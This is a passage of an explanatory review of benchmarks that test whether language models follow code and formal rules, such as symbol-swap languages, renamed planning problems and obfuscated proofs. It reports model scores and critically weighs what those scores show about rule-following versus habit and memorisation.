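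On the C pairs, the average model did no better than guessing, and some models did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.5% on 400 pairs, too low to be bad luck, so some feature of the code must have led it to wrong answers. Wei and colleagues found that models tended to judge equivalence by how alike the programs looked. In CUDA and assembly, where equivalent programs can look very different, models often failed to recognize equivalent pairs. Length alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because the assembly programs average 14 lines and the Python programs with renamed variables average 70.

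The best model overall was o4-mini, with 82.3%. Sun and colleagues retested it on two of the Python categories and got scores five to seven points lower, perhaps because they used a different prompt. They also built a new set of program pairs from contest solutions by different people. On the Python pairs, o4-mini recognised 80% of the equivalent ones and 93% of the inequivalent ones. Separate figures matter because a model that always answers "yes" would score 100% on equivalent pairs and 0% on inequivalent ones. Mistral 7B came close to this, with 100% and 2%.

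o4-mini judged each of 900 pairs of programs three times and gave inconsistent answers on 162. It was wrong at least twice on 81 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash both failed on 24 of those. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be correct. Sun and colleagues checked 72 of the 81 pairs by hand and found that 17 were mislabeled. The labels come from contest tests, and two programs that pass the same tests can still differ on an untested input.

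### Finding the same fault twice

This function is supposed to add up all the prices in a list:

```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for i in range(len(prices) - 1):
        s = s + prices[i]
    return s
```

The fault is in the third line, where "− 1" makes the loop stop before the last price. A tester could then write in a comment that the function finds the lowest price, and add a block of code under `if False:`, which never runs. Neither change affects what the function does, so a model that found the fault because it knows how `range` counts should find it again.

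Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested how well nine models find faults in programs, using 600,010 tasks. They put simple faults into 637 Python and 670 Java programs, averaging about 250 lines, and gave the models the programs with descriptions of their purpose. When a model found a fault, they edited the program without removing the fault and asked the same model again in a fresh conversation. The edits added misleading comments, misleading variable names or code that never runs, and in Java they also changed the order of the functions. The paper, *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?*, reports that after such edits the models no longer found the same fault in 78% of the faulty programs.

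The 78% loss is a percentage of the edited tasks, which include only faults that the same model had already found. If a model found 100 of 500 faults and the tester made one edited copy for each of the 100, a 78% loss would mean that the model missed the fault in 78 copies. The 400 faults it never found would not count. One faulty program can yield many edited copies, so the figure is also not strictly a share of bugs or programs. The results for each type of edit fit this reading, since models still found the fault in 28.7% of copies with misleading names, 24.6% with misleading comments and 18.5% with dead code.

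However, Haroon and colleagues don't report how often a model finds the same fault again in an unedited copy, which would serve as a control. A model that finds a fault half the time will miss it half the time on a second attempt, even if nothing has changed. Many of the original successes may have been this unreliable, because the models were often weak at finding faults even before the edits. For example, GPT-4o found only 14.4% of the Python faults in which a loop ran one step too few or too many. The models also had to give the faulty line's number, so a model could recognise the right statement and still miscount, especially after an edit that added lines.

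The effect of repeated edits is better evidence. Accuracy fell from 43.0% with one edit to 27.6% with eight in Python, and from 14.8% to 6.7% in Java. Inconsistency between attempts would not produce a steady decline. The harmless edits do seem to have distracted the models, but how much of the 78% they account for is unknown. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

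### Care, memory and long runs

The main objection to all these tests is that working through a program by hand takes care and memory as well as knowledge of the language. Someone who knows every rule of Python is still likely to slip somewhere in a thousand steps. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and one slip spoils the answer, then with the same knowledge of the rules it will be right on 99.5% of five-step runs but only 37% of thousand-step runs.

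Some very low scores are weak evidence of poor understanding. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the complete record of a program's run only 5.6% of the time. These records could be up to 300 lines long, and the test consisted of the items on which two other models had done worst. A model with a 99% chance of getting each line right would reproduce a complete 300-line record about 5% of the time.

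Chen and colleagues tested newer models without tools in October 2026. They took 371 programs, mostly contest solutions, and gave each one a shorter and a longer run. One program's loop ran 5 times in the shorter run and 1,002 times in the longer. For the longer run, they also asked the models for the values of several variables at a set point inside the loop and again just after it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, counting missing answers as wrong.

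| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |

These results give the objection considerable support. The program is identical in the two output columns, so a model that knows enough Python for the shorter run usually knows enough for the longer one. In the Python cases, the four models with high reasoning effort were right on the shorter run but wrong on the longer one 339 times, and the reverse happened only 26 times. Reducing GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, which it can use to keep track of intermediate steps, halved its score even on the shorter runs.

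Chen and colleagues point out that the longer inputs can also lead the program through different branches and produce larger numbers. After they controlled for question type, model and program collection, neither the length of a run nor the amount of data in memory clearly predicted errors. Spiess and colleagues did find that average accuracy was lower in runs with more decisions, such as whether to repeat a loop. Across their 14 models, it was 58.5% with at most one decision and 33.7% with 28 or more, but Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline.

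The values inside a loop are harder to guess from the program's purpose than its final output is, just as "postage due" was harder to guess than "free postage". The low scores in that column may mean that models sometimes reach the right output without following the run. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) found something similar with 480 questions about larger Python projects, where models often inferred what code was intended to do but had trouble reconstructing what happened when it ran. But Chen and colleagues' questions about values are also harder because the model has to stop at the right moment and get several values right at once.

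The number of steps can't explain all of the errors. GPT-5.2 lost 23 points when Spiess and colleagues just renamed the variables, which left the number of steps unchanged. GPT-4's mistake with "xxxxaaee" can't be explained this way either, because that example takes only two steps.

A model may get even a short program wrong for reasons other than misunderstanding a rule. *CWM* (2025) reports that CWM, Meta's full-sized model trained on records of running programs, scored 94% on CRUXEval with written reasoning. *Debugging code world models* (2026) found that text outputs made up 46% of the answers but 73% of CWM's failures. A token often holds several letters, so a model may have trouble removing letters one at a time even if it has learned exactly what `rstrip` does.

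Human scores would help to show how many of a model's slips to excuse, but few are available for comparison. Gu and colleagues chose functions that they thought a good programmer could work out in about a minute without notes, but this was a design rule, not a measurement. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) lists several experiments in which psychologists and software researchers asked people to predict outputs. In one, 73 people gave 6,069 answers about C code containing "atoms of confusion", small patterns that readers tend to misinterpret. Because these experiments used different programs from the model tests, they don't show whether a careful programmer with paper would beat GPT-5.6 Sol's 77% on the longer runs.

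A tester can avoid much of the problem by asking about one step at a time. For the toy system, this means giving the model the rules, the facts now in memory and a list of which rules have already fired, and asking what the next cycle will do. If a model answers a hundred such questions correctly but makes mistakes in a run of a hundred cycles, the cause is carelessness or memory. If it repeatedly picks the rule with the fewest conditions, it has reversed the system's method for choosing between rules, which can't be explained as a slip.

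## Changing the rules while keeping the symbols

A model that correctly predicts what a Python program prints may be applying Python's rules, or it may be relying on what such symbols usually do. Both give the same answer in ordinary Python. To tell them apart, a tester changes what some of the symbols do, tells the model about the change, and asks it about a program. If the model works from the stated rules, its answers should change accordingly.

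The simplest kind is a symbol swap, in which familiar symbols exchange meanings. Suppose that + now means subtraction and - means addition, and the program is

```
x = 7 + 2
y = x - 3
z = y + x
```

The first line now sets x to 5, because 7 + 2 means 7 minus 2. The second adds 3, which gives 8, and the third subtracts 5 from 8.

| How the model reads the program | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rules throughout | 9 | 6 | 15 |
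| Swapped rules throughout | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Swap forgotten on the first line only | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Swap forgotten on the last line only | 5 | 8 | 13 |

A model that ignores the swap answers 9, 6 and 15, which is easy to tell from a slip in arithmetic. It helps to ask for all three values, because a model that forgets the swap only on the first line still gets z right, since x cancels out of z under the swapped rules.

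### Swapped functions and other early tests

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tests language models on Python code in which two functions have swapped names. After a line such as `len, print = print, len`, correct code must use each name in its new sense. All four first-generation GPT-3 models preferred code that used the names in the old sense, and the larger models did worse than the smaller ones. The preference was weaker for functions from particular projects and libraries than for Python's built-in functions, which are more standardised. We would expect both results from a habit that grows with exposure. But these models had no training in following instructions, so the results are weak evidence about later models.

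In the same year, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models counterfactual tasks, which change one assumption behind a familiar task. In base-nine addition, for example, 7 + 5 is 13, meaning one nine and three ones. The models could do many of these tasks, but they did clearly worse than on the ordinary versions.

Neither test included a definition of Python or arithmetic, so the models had to supply most of the rules themselves. A wrong answer could therefore also come from a rule the model had not learned.

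### A small language that comes with its rules

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty in *PLSemanticsBench* by giving models the complete definition of a language along with each program. The language, C\*, is a simplified C with whole numbers, if-else statements and while loops, but no functions or arrays. In the title of their 2026 revision, they claim that language models rely on priors rather than semantics.

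They wrote the definition in two styles. One is the small-step style of Plotkin's notes, with 78 rules. Addition needs three of them: one works out the left-hand side, one works out the right-hand side, and one adds the two numbers. The other style belongs to the K framework, a tool that builds a working interpreter from a language's rules. It needs only 36 rules, because K works out the two sides by itself. Its rule for addition is

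I1 + I2 => I1 +Int I2

The plain + is the symbol in the program, +Int adds whole numbers, and the arrow means "becomes". Replacing +Int with -Int on the right of the arrow swaps the symbols.

The programs come in three sets.

| Set | Programs | Median lines | Median length of a run, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 162 | 19 | 20 |
| Translated by a language model | 165 | 106 | 180 |
| Machine-generated | 165 | 794 | 190 |

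The researchers made the hand-written programs by adapting C++ solutions to published exercises and replacing meaningful names with random ones. A language model translated the second set from contest solutions. A fuzzer, a tool that assembles random valid programs, produced the third, with loops and conditions nested far more deeply than people usually nest them.

Each program has one version for the usual rules and one for each of two rule changes. The first change, a symbol swap, exchanges + with -, \* with /, < with >, "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". The second replaces the operators and keywords with characters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script, and only the rules in the prompt define these characters.

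A model might fail only because it can't read rules in this notation, so Thimmaiah and colleagues added a multiple-choice check. In one half, the model is given an English description and picks the matching rule from five. In the other half, it is given a rule and picks the description. Where possible, the wrong options come from the same part of the language. For example, the model may have to tell the rule that adds two numbers from the one that first evaluates the left-hand side.

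In the 2025 version of the study, the researchers rewrite the programs along with the rules, but the 2026 version describes the programs as identical and only the rules as altered. Either way, a model that reads + as addition will give wrong answers. With rewriting, the three-line example becomes x = 7 - 2, y = x + 3, z = y - x. The right answers are still 9, 6 and 15, but a model that ignores the swap gives 5, 8 and 3.

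If a test keeps the program the same but changes < to mean "greater than", a loop may not run at all or may never stop. The changed version may then be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the model's habit of reading < as "less than". Rewriting the program to fit the new meaning avoids this problem but keeps the original results, so a model that remembers the answer to a published exercise could be right without reading the rules.

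### Short programs

The main task is to predict the final value of every variable, and an answer counts as correct only if all the values are right. The table shows the percentage of hand-written programs that each of six models got right. All except Llama are reasoning models, and Llama was prompted to explain its steps before answering. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B is a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

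| Model | No rules given | Usual rules (K) | Swap (K) | New symbols (K) | Swap (small-step) | New symbols (small-step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 | 3 | 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 | 2 | 48 |

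Two differences between these columns are useful:

- effect of supplying the rules = accuracy with the usual rules − accuracy with no rules
- effect of the swap = accuracy under the swap − accuracy with the usual rules

The first difference is small for every model here, at 9 points for DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, 7 for Gemini and −1 for GPT-5-mini. C\* looks so much like C that a model can run most of these programs without a definition, so a score of 99% or 100% under the usual rules is almost no evidence that the model used those rules. The second difference is much more informative, at −3 points for Gemini and −72 for DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, although their scores under the usual rules are only 7 points apart.

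Chance variation can't explain a gap this large. Thimmaiah and colleagues ran each reasoning model three times, and the standard deviation between runs was usually below 2 points. The largest was 5.2 points, for DeepSeek-Qwen's result of 21%. The researchers read through wrong answers under the swap and found that the main cause was models still using the old meanings.

### Not knowing a rule and failing to override a habit

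A model can fail under a swap because it cannot use a rule given only in the prompt, or because it could use the rule but falls back on the symbol's usual meaning. New symbols help to tell these causes apart, since the model depends on the stated rules just as much but has no usual meaning to fall back on.

DeepSeek-Qwen 32B was right on 72% of the programs with new symbols and 21% with the swap, in the same notation. On at least half of the programs, it could apply stated rules when the symbols were new but not when they were familiar. Some of the 72% may come from guesswork, because a symbol's position often shows that it means "becomes" or "while", and the prompt contains a worked example of addition. But position alone doesn't distinguish multiplication from division.

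Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested four older models without reasoning training in two ways, asking either for only the answer or for an explanation of the steps first. With K rules and new symbols, writing out the steps raised the scores from 8–14% to 38–56%. Under the swap, the scores stayed between 2% and 8% either way, and writing out the steps slightly lowered them in three of the four models. Explaining the steps helped these models apply unfamiliar rules, but it did not help them set aside the symbols' usual meanings, and may even have led them to carry out the wrong operations more carefully.

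People show a similar effect in the Stroop task, where they might see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the colour of the ink. They are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and the ink agree, but nobody concludes that they don't know what blue is or misunderstood the instructions. A symbol swap may likewise measure how well a model resists habit. If so, a low score is poor evidence that the model doesn't understand the rules.

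This explains DeepSeek-Qwen's results better than a plain inability to use rules does, but it doesn't excuse them entirely. People in the Stroop task have to answer quickly and still name most of the colours correctly. DeepSeek-Qwen could reason in writing, with the rules in front of it, but was right only 21% of the time in one notation and 3% in the other. A model that can recite a rule but hardly ever follows it has little practical grasp of the system. A fair comparison would need people to work through the swapped programs with the rule sheet beside them.

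QwQ 32B's results are harder to explain. Under the swap, it was right on 71% of the programs with rules in K notation, but only 7% with rules in small-step notation. The symbols and their new meanings were the same, so the strength of the old habit can't fully explain the gap. K's notation may make the change easier to notice, because -Int stands out beside a plain +, whereas the small-step rule writes the operation with the same minus sign that programmers type. But o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, 63% against 41%. Testing QwQ in only one notation would have given a misleading picture of its performance in the other.

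Models may split a rare character into several tokens, which makes the prompt longer and perhaps harder to follow, but this wasn't what made the new symbols hard for GPT-4o-mini. When Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated the test with symbols that each take up one token, the model's accuracy with K rules and written steps was 16.9%, compared with 18.1% for the rare characters.

The distinction between ignorance and habit also matters outside experiments. Python lets programmers define what + does to a new kind of object, and Thimmaiah and colleagues give an example in which X(10) + X(3) produces 7. If a model can apply such a definition but keeps adding out of habit, DeepSeek-Qwen's results suggest that giving the operation its own name could help a great deal. A new name won't help a model that can't apply a definition from the prompt at all.

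### Choosing rules and writing out a whole run

Two further tasks require the model to name the rules themselves. In one, the model sees a single statement and the current values of the variables, and must list the rules that apply, in order. For example, if the statement is a loop that runs while n is at most 0, and n is 100, the small-step answer has six rules. They open the loop, begin evaluating its condition, begin evaluating the comparison, look up n, evaluate the comparison to false, and exit the loop. The researchers replaced loop bodies with a command to halt, so the model doesn't have to track changing values.

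Gemini listed the rules correctly for 90% to 99% of the statements with every notation and rule change the researchers used. Many weaker models also did about as well under the swap as under the usual rules. With small-step rules, Llama without written steps scored 32% in both cases, although its accuracy on final values fell from 25% to 5% under the swap.

The likely reason is that this task often doesn't require the model to apply the swap. To find the rule for a + b, it only has to look for the rule with a plus sign in that place, without working out the result. Comparisons are an exception in the small-step style, where "true" and "false" have separate rules. A steady score on this task therefore shows that a model can match a statement to a rule, but not that it can follow the rule.

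In the last task, the model must write out the complete run of a program, with every rule and the values after each step. Gemini again scored best, at 35%, and most models without reasoning training scored zero. Gemini reached 35% under both rule changes with small-step rules but only 32% under the usual ones, so changing the rules can't be what made the task hard for it. A full run is long, and one error makes the whole answer wrong. Even the short example in the prompt, which declares two variables, sets one to 0 and halts inside its first loop, takes ten steps. Since Gemini nearly always picked the right rules for a single statement, its trouble with complete runs seems to come more from lapses in care and memory than from not knowing the rules.

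The swap did lower o3-mini's score for complete runs with K rules, from 19% to 3%, while new symbols lowered it only to 13%.

### Long programs and the strongest model

Thimmaiah and colleagues acknowledge that one of their eleven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed reliable when the rules changed. On short programs, it is a counterexample to their general conclusion. It could not have been right about 97% of the swapped programs if it had relied on the usual meanings of the symbols. It was one of the newest models tested and dates from 2025, so the best current models can probably handle short swapped programs at least as well.

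Longer programs are a different matter. The table shows the percentages for Gemini.

| Programs and notation | Usual rules | Swap | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated, K | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| Translated, small-step | 94 | 87 | 93 |
| Machine-generated, K | 69 | 26 | 49 |
| Machine-generated, small-step | 69 | 39 | 47 |

On the machine-generated programs with K rules, Gemini's score fell 43 points under the swap and 20 points with new symbols, which had no old meaning to fall back on. If looking up unfamiliar rules lowers the score about equally in both conditions, roughly half of the loss under the swap is not due to habit. With small-step rules, the drops were 30 and 22 points, so habit would explain even less of the loss.

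The two kinds of error also seem to differ in how many variables they affect. On the same programs with K rules, Gemini gave the correct value for 94% of the variables under the usual rules, 85% with new symbols and 53% under the swap. So with new symbols it often got a program wrong because of a few variables, while under the swap it got nearly half of them wrong. These percentages warrant some caution, because many of the variables are loop counters, which the fuzzer creates for every loop.

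A small, constant rate of lapses could explain Gemini's drop from 97% to 26%, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini only appeared to follow the swapped rules on short programs. A model that falls back on the old meaning of a swapped symbol once in every 300 uses, on average, would get through 10 uses without a lapse 97% of the time, but through 300 uses only 37% of the time. Gemini's score under the swap was 97% of its usual score on the hand-written programs and 38% of its usual score on the machine-generated ones. The median hand-written program carries out 9 assignments, while the median machine-generated program carries out 86, often with several operators in each.

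The translated programs fit this account less well. They run for almost as many steps as the machine-generated ones, but Gemini kept about 90% of its usual score on them, so the number of steps can't be the only difficulty. The machine-generated programs' code is also more than seven times as long, with denser expressions and deeper nesting, and Gemini may apply the new meanings less reliably when the code is that long and complex.

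"Lean on priors" fairly describes what DeepSeek-Qwen 32B and the weaker models did under the swap. The phrase fits Gemini less well, because Gemini can follow swapped rules, though not dependably in long, dense programs. An engineer could rely on it to explain a short swapped rule, but not to run 800 lines of code by hand.

### Predicting whether a program will fail

The tasks in PLSemanticsBench require both understanding the rules and doing long calculations. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrEx, a test meant to require less calculation. It uses the same language, but the model only has to say whether a program runs successfully and, if not, which rule it violates.

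They started with 491 valid programs from the earlier collection. From each one they made five invalid programs, 2,455 in all, by inserting one error:

- a "break" command outside any loop
- a "continue" command outside any loop
- division by zero
- taking a remainder after division by zero
- using a variable that the program never declares

With six equally common answers, guessing scores about 17%.

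Marinov and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights and at most 32 billion parameters. The table gives percentages with K rules for the three strongest models, including a second set for one of them when it had to answer directly.

| Model | Hand-written: usual | Hand-written: swap | Hand-written: new symbols | Generated: usual | Generated: swap | Generated: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
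| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 | 89 | 58 | 68 |
| Ministral 3 14B, written steps | 99 | 79 | 91 | 88 | 54 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, written steps | 99 | 81 | 72 | 73 | 48 | 24 |
| Ministral 3 14B, direct answer | 90 | 75 | 32 | 65 | 37 | 24 |

Across all the models and both notations, the median loss on hand-written programs was 19 points under the swap and 32 points with new symbols. In PLSemanticsBench, however, the swap caused the larger loss. The results probably differ because the two tests ask different questions.

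A program's final values depend on nearly every operator it uses, so a model that ignores the swap gets almost every program wrong. In PrEx, only one of the five errors depends directly on a swapped symbol. Under the swap, \* means division, so the invalid expression 3045 / 0 becomes 3045 \* 0. A model that ignores the swap reads this as multiplication and answers that the program succeeds. It can still recognise most valid programs and the other four errors, because the swap does not change "break", "continue", the remainder sign or variable names. Such a model could be right about five of the six kinds of program, or 83%.

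No model scored higher under the swap than a model that ignored it would have. The highest score on hand-written programs was 81%, and DeepSeek-Qwen's fall from 99% to 77% is about what one would expect if it had ignored the swap and made a few other mistakes. The median loss of 19 points is also close to the largest loss that ignoring the swap would cause on these programs. Marinov and colleagues did find, however, that models missed more divisions by zero under the swap.

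New symbols, by contrast, affect the whole program. A model can't tell that "break" stands outside a loop until it works out which symbol means "break" and which means "while". Marinov and colleagues found that new symbols made errors involving "break" and "continue" harder to detect, more so than other errors. Many of their models were also small or had to answer directly, and such models did badly with new symbols in PLSemanticsBench too.

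On hand-written programs, new symbols were harder than the swap for the median model but not for the two best models, though Marinov and colleagues describe them as consistently harder. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, which was given both tests, lost 22 points to the swap and only 1 to the new symbols on hand-written programs with K rules. Ministral with written steps also lost more to the swap. Weak models seem to have trouble using stated rules at all, whereas stronger ones can use them but still fall back on familiar meanings.

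On machine-generated programs, DeepSeek-Qwen fell from its usual 89% to 58% under the swap. Ignoring the swap should have lowered it only to about 74%. The further drop may be due to the fuzzer often writing multiplications by zero, which are harmless but look like divisions by zero after the swap. A model that ignores the swap will then report errors in valid programs, and may name the wrong error in invalid ones.

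Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on their training instead of applying the rules systematically. The results for the swap support this for the models they tested. The results for new symbols support the slightly different conclusion that familiar symbols had been helping the models under the usual rules, since a model can't misread a star as addition out of habit if it has never seen a star used that way.

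The grading was also strict about rule numbers. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen correctly reported a remainder after division by zero but cited Rule 24 instead of Rule 23, and the answer counted as wrong. Numbering mistakes like this are weak evidence of whether a model understands the rule.

Before testing a model on a changed rule, a tester should work out what a model that ignored the change would score. For instance, reversing step 2 of the toy system doesn't change the final facts in the postage example, so a model that ignored the reversal would get them all right. Asking which fact the first cycle adds would detect such a model, because the reversal changes the answer from "postage due" to "free postage".

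## Replacing meaningful names with random ones

Unlike a symbol swap, consistent renaming leaves the formal system itself alone. It gives every name that an author chose one new name throughout. These are the postage rules with their facts renamed:

- Rule A: IF dax, THEN add "wug".
- Rule B: IF fep and no wug, THEN add "blick".
- Rule C: IF fep and wug, THEN add "tove".

Given "dax" and "fep", the toy system runs exactly as before, but a reader can no longer use what they know about shops.

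Researchers often use renaming to look for memorisation. If a model has seen a published task and its solution, the familiar names may help it recall the solution, and random names should make this harder. Researchers test the model on both the original and the renamed version, and take a lower score on the renamed one as evidence of memorisation. This inference assumes that the renamed version is otherwise just as hard. Renaming makes no difference to an interpreter, but a model might also do worse because it has lost useful hints about the subject, or because it confuses the new names with each other.

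### Blocksworld with other words

In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, the planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests, includes renamed versions that use misleading words or random strings. In one, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "is on" becomes "craves". A conventional planning program treats the original and renamed versions as the same problem.

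Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on 600 planning problems with three to five blocks. Among models without reasoning training, the best solved 62.6% of the original problems, but none solved even 5% of the renamed ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the originals, 52.8% when misleading words replaced the names, and 37.3% when random strings did. Its average time per problem rose from 40 seconds on the originals to 83 with misleading words and 111 with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that on a second kind of planning problem, it solved 94% of the originals and 52% of the renamed versions.

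The older models' scores may have collapsed partly because the models had been recalling solutions, but the drop doesn't measure memorisation alone. When Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 what each renamed term meant, it still solved only 10% of the renamed problems, compared with about 35% of the originals. GPT-4 could have used this translation to restore the familiar words and then recalled whatever it knew, so much of its difficulty must have been in using the translation.

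Renaming hurts newer models much less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 harder tasks from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They replaced the names with random strings. The table shows how many tasks the models solved, with a leading conventional planner for comparison.

| Solver | All 360, original | All 360, renamed | Blocksworld (45), original | Blocksworld (45), renamed |
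|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks when the names were random. The tasks were new, so memorized solutions are very unlikely to explain the drop. The familiar names may have helped it retrieve strategies it had learned for these domains.

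Random names don't always hide a familiar problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure, and never recognised the other four. With random names, its score fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 on the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 on the others. This suggests that recognition didn't keep its score up, since the score should then have fallen further on the domains it never recognised.

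### The choice of new names

The drop in accuracy after renaming can depend heavily on the new names, though tests usually report only one drop. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tried 15 sets of names on the same 300 Blocksworld puzzles. The reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 96% with the original names, but between 5% and 47% with the new ones, depending on the set. It did worst when the new words suggested another coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting. With one set of random strings, it identified the puzzles as Blocksworld and wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with the usual 15,000 to 20,000.

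Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found similar variation in a language much closer to the toy system. The Game Description Language defines games by rules that derive facts from other facts, and any fact that the rules don't derive again disappears after each move. Given the rules of a game and five moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to list every fact that held afterwards. Across 35 games, it got the whole list right this often:

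| Names in the rules | Entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% |
| Random strings | 64.3% |
| Numbered placeholders (term1, term2) | 58.3% |
| Unrelated dictionary words (chair, forest) | 52.3% |

Replacing the names with random strings lowered the score by 9 points, and replacing them with dictionary words lowered it by 21. Neither figure can measure how much the model had memorised. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that random strings are easy to confuse with each other and that dictionary words bring in meanings that conflict with the rules. The drop with random strings also grew from 9 points after one move to 18 after ten, as it would if the model had a small extra chance of mixing up two names at each move.

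Familiar names can also make models perform worse. In one game about farmers, a player who buys one kind of goods loses any other kind they hold, because the game has no rule that players keep what they own. The Gemini models applied this common-sense rule anyway and got the resulting facts wrong. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs that solve planning problems, and the models sometimes did better when the problem used (p2 o1 o3) instead of (at dog kitchen).

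### Arithmetic in disguise

The Natural Number Game teaches people to prove theorems in the proof assistant Lean. Players build up arithmetic from a few axioms and may use only what they have already proved. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) created the Obfuscated Natural Number Game by scrambling the names of the original game's definitions, operators, axioms and theorems. It was designed to test whether models can reason in an unfamiliar theory using only the definitions and theorems in the prompt.

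The test has 68 problems at six noise levels, λ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The probability of replacing each character is

P = λ^2.5

so the level 0.2 changes about 2% of characters, 0.6 changes about 28%, and 1 changes all of them. Further random insertions and deletions alter the names a little more. Five models attempted every problem five times at each level, and Lean checked the proofs.

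GPT-4o (p = 0.024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.0001) lost accuracy. The differences between levels were not statistically significant for the three models with reasoning training, GPT-5 (p = 0.086), DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.157) and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (p = 0.308). All five models took significantly longer on the renamed problems.

Li's conclusion that the reasoning models maintained the same accuracy doesn't follow from a non-significant result. A p-value of 0.086 means that if the noise level made no difference to GPT-5, chance would produce differences at least this large in about 9% of such experiments. That is weak evidence of a difference. With five runs per level, the test could easily miss a drop of a few points. To show that accuracy is practically equal, a researcher has to decide how large a loss would matter and then collect enough data to rule out a loss of that size.

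The longer times are consistent with unfamiliar definitions being harder for models to follow. Some of the extra time may come from length, since random strings usually take more tokens than English words. Taking longer isn't a failure of understanding, and people would probably slow down too.

The renamed theory is still arithmetic, with a starting element, an operation that gives the next element, and a rule for proof by induction. A model that knows arithmetic well might therefore recognise the pattern and reuse a familiar proof. Li acknowledges this, but reports that no model explicitly translated the names back or mentioned the axioms of arithmetic. A model may still use a familiar proof pattern without naming it. Testing whether a model can reason in an unfamiliar theory would require axioms that don't describe a familiar subject under any names.

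### What names tell a reader of code

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested how much models rely on names to understand ordinary code. They first asked models to summarise what a piece of code is for. When they replaced the names, GPT-4o's score for summarising whole Python classes (groups of related functions) fell from 87.3 to 58.7. GPT-4o recognised one class as a game of Minesweeper in the original, but described the renamed version line by line. Its score for summarising programming-contest solutions fell only from 73.4 to 70.1, since those programs mostly use short names like a and n already.

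The Minesweeper example doesn't show that GPT-4o misunderstands Python. Replacing the names removed some of the information about what the program was for. Likewise, a person who knows the toy system perfectly can't tell that the rules about wugs and blicks are for a shop.

Predicting a program's output is different, because names don't affect the output. Le and colleagues replaced the names in 96 of the more complex contest solutions with four kinds of new names and asked models to predict the output. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions.

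| Model | Original | Numbered (var1) | Look-alike strings | Words from another field | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Le and colleagues suggest that the original names helped models retrieve memorised answers. They tested this by changing the inputs and counting how often a model still gave the old output. GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. Llama's counts were 9, 5 and 3. This is good evidence that both models had memorised some answers and that the names helped retrieve them.

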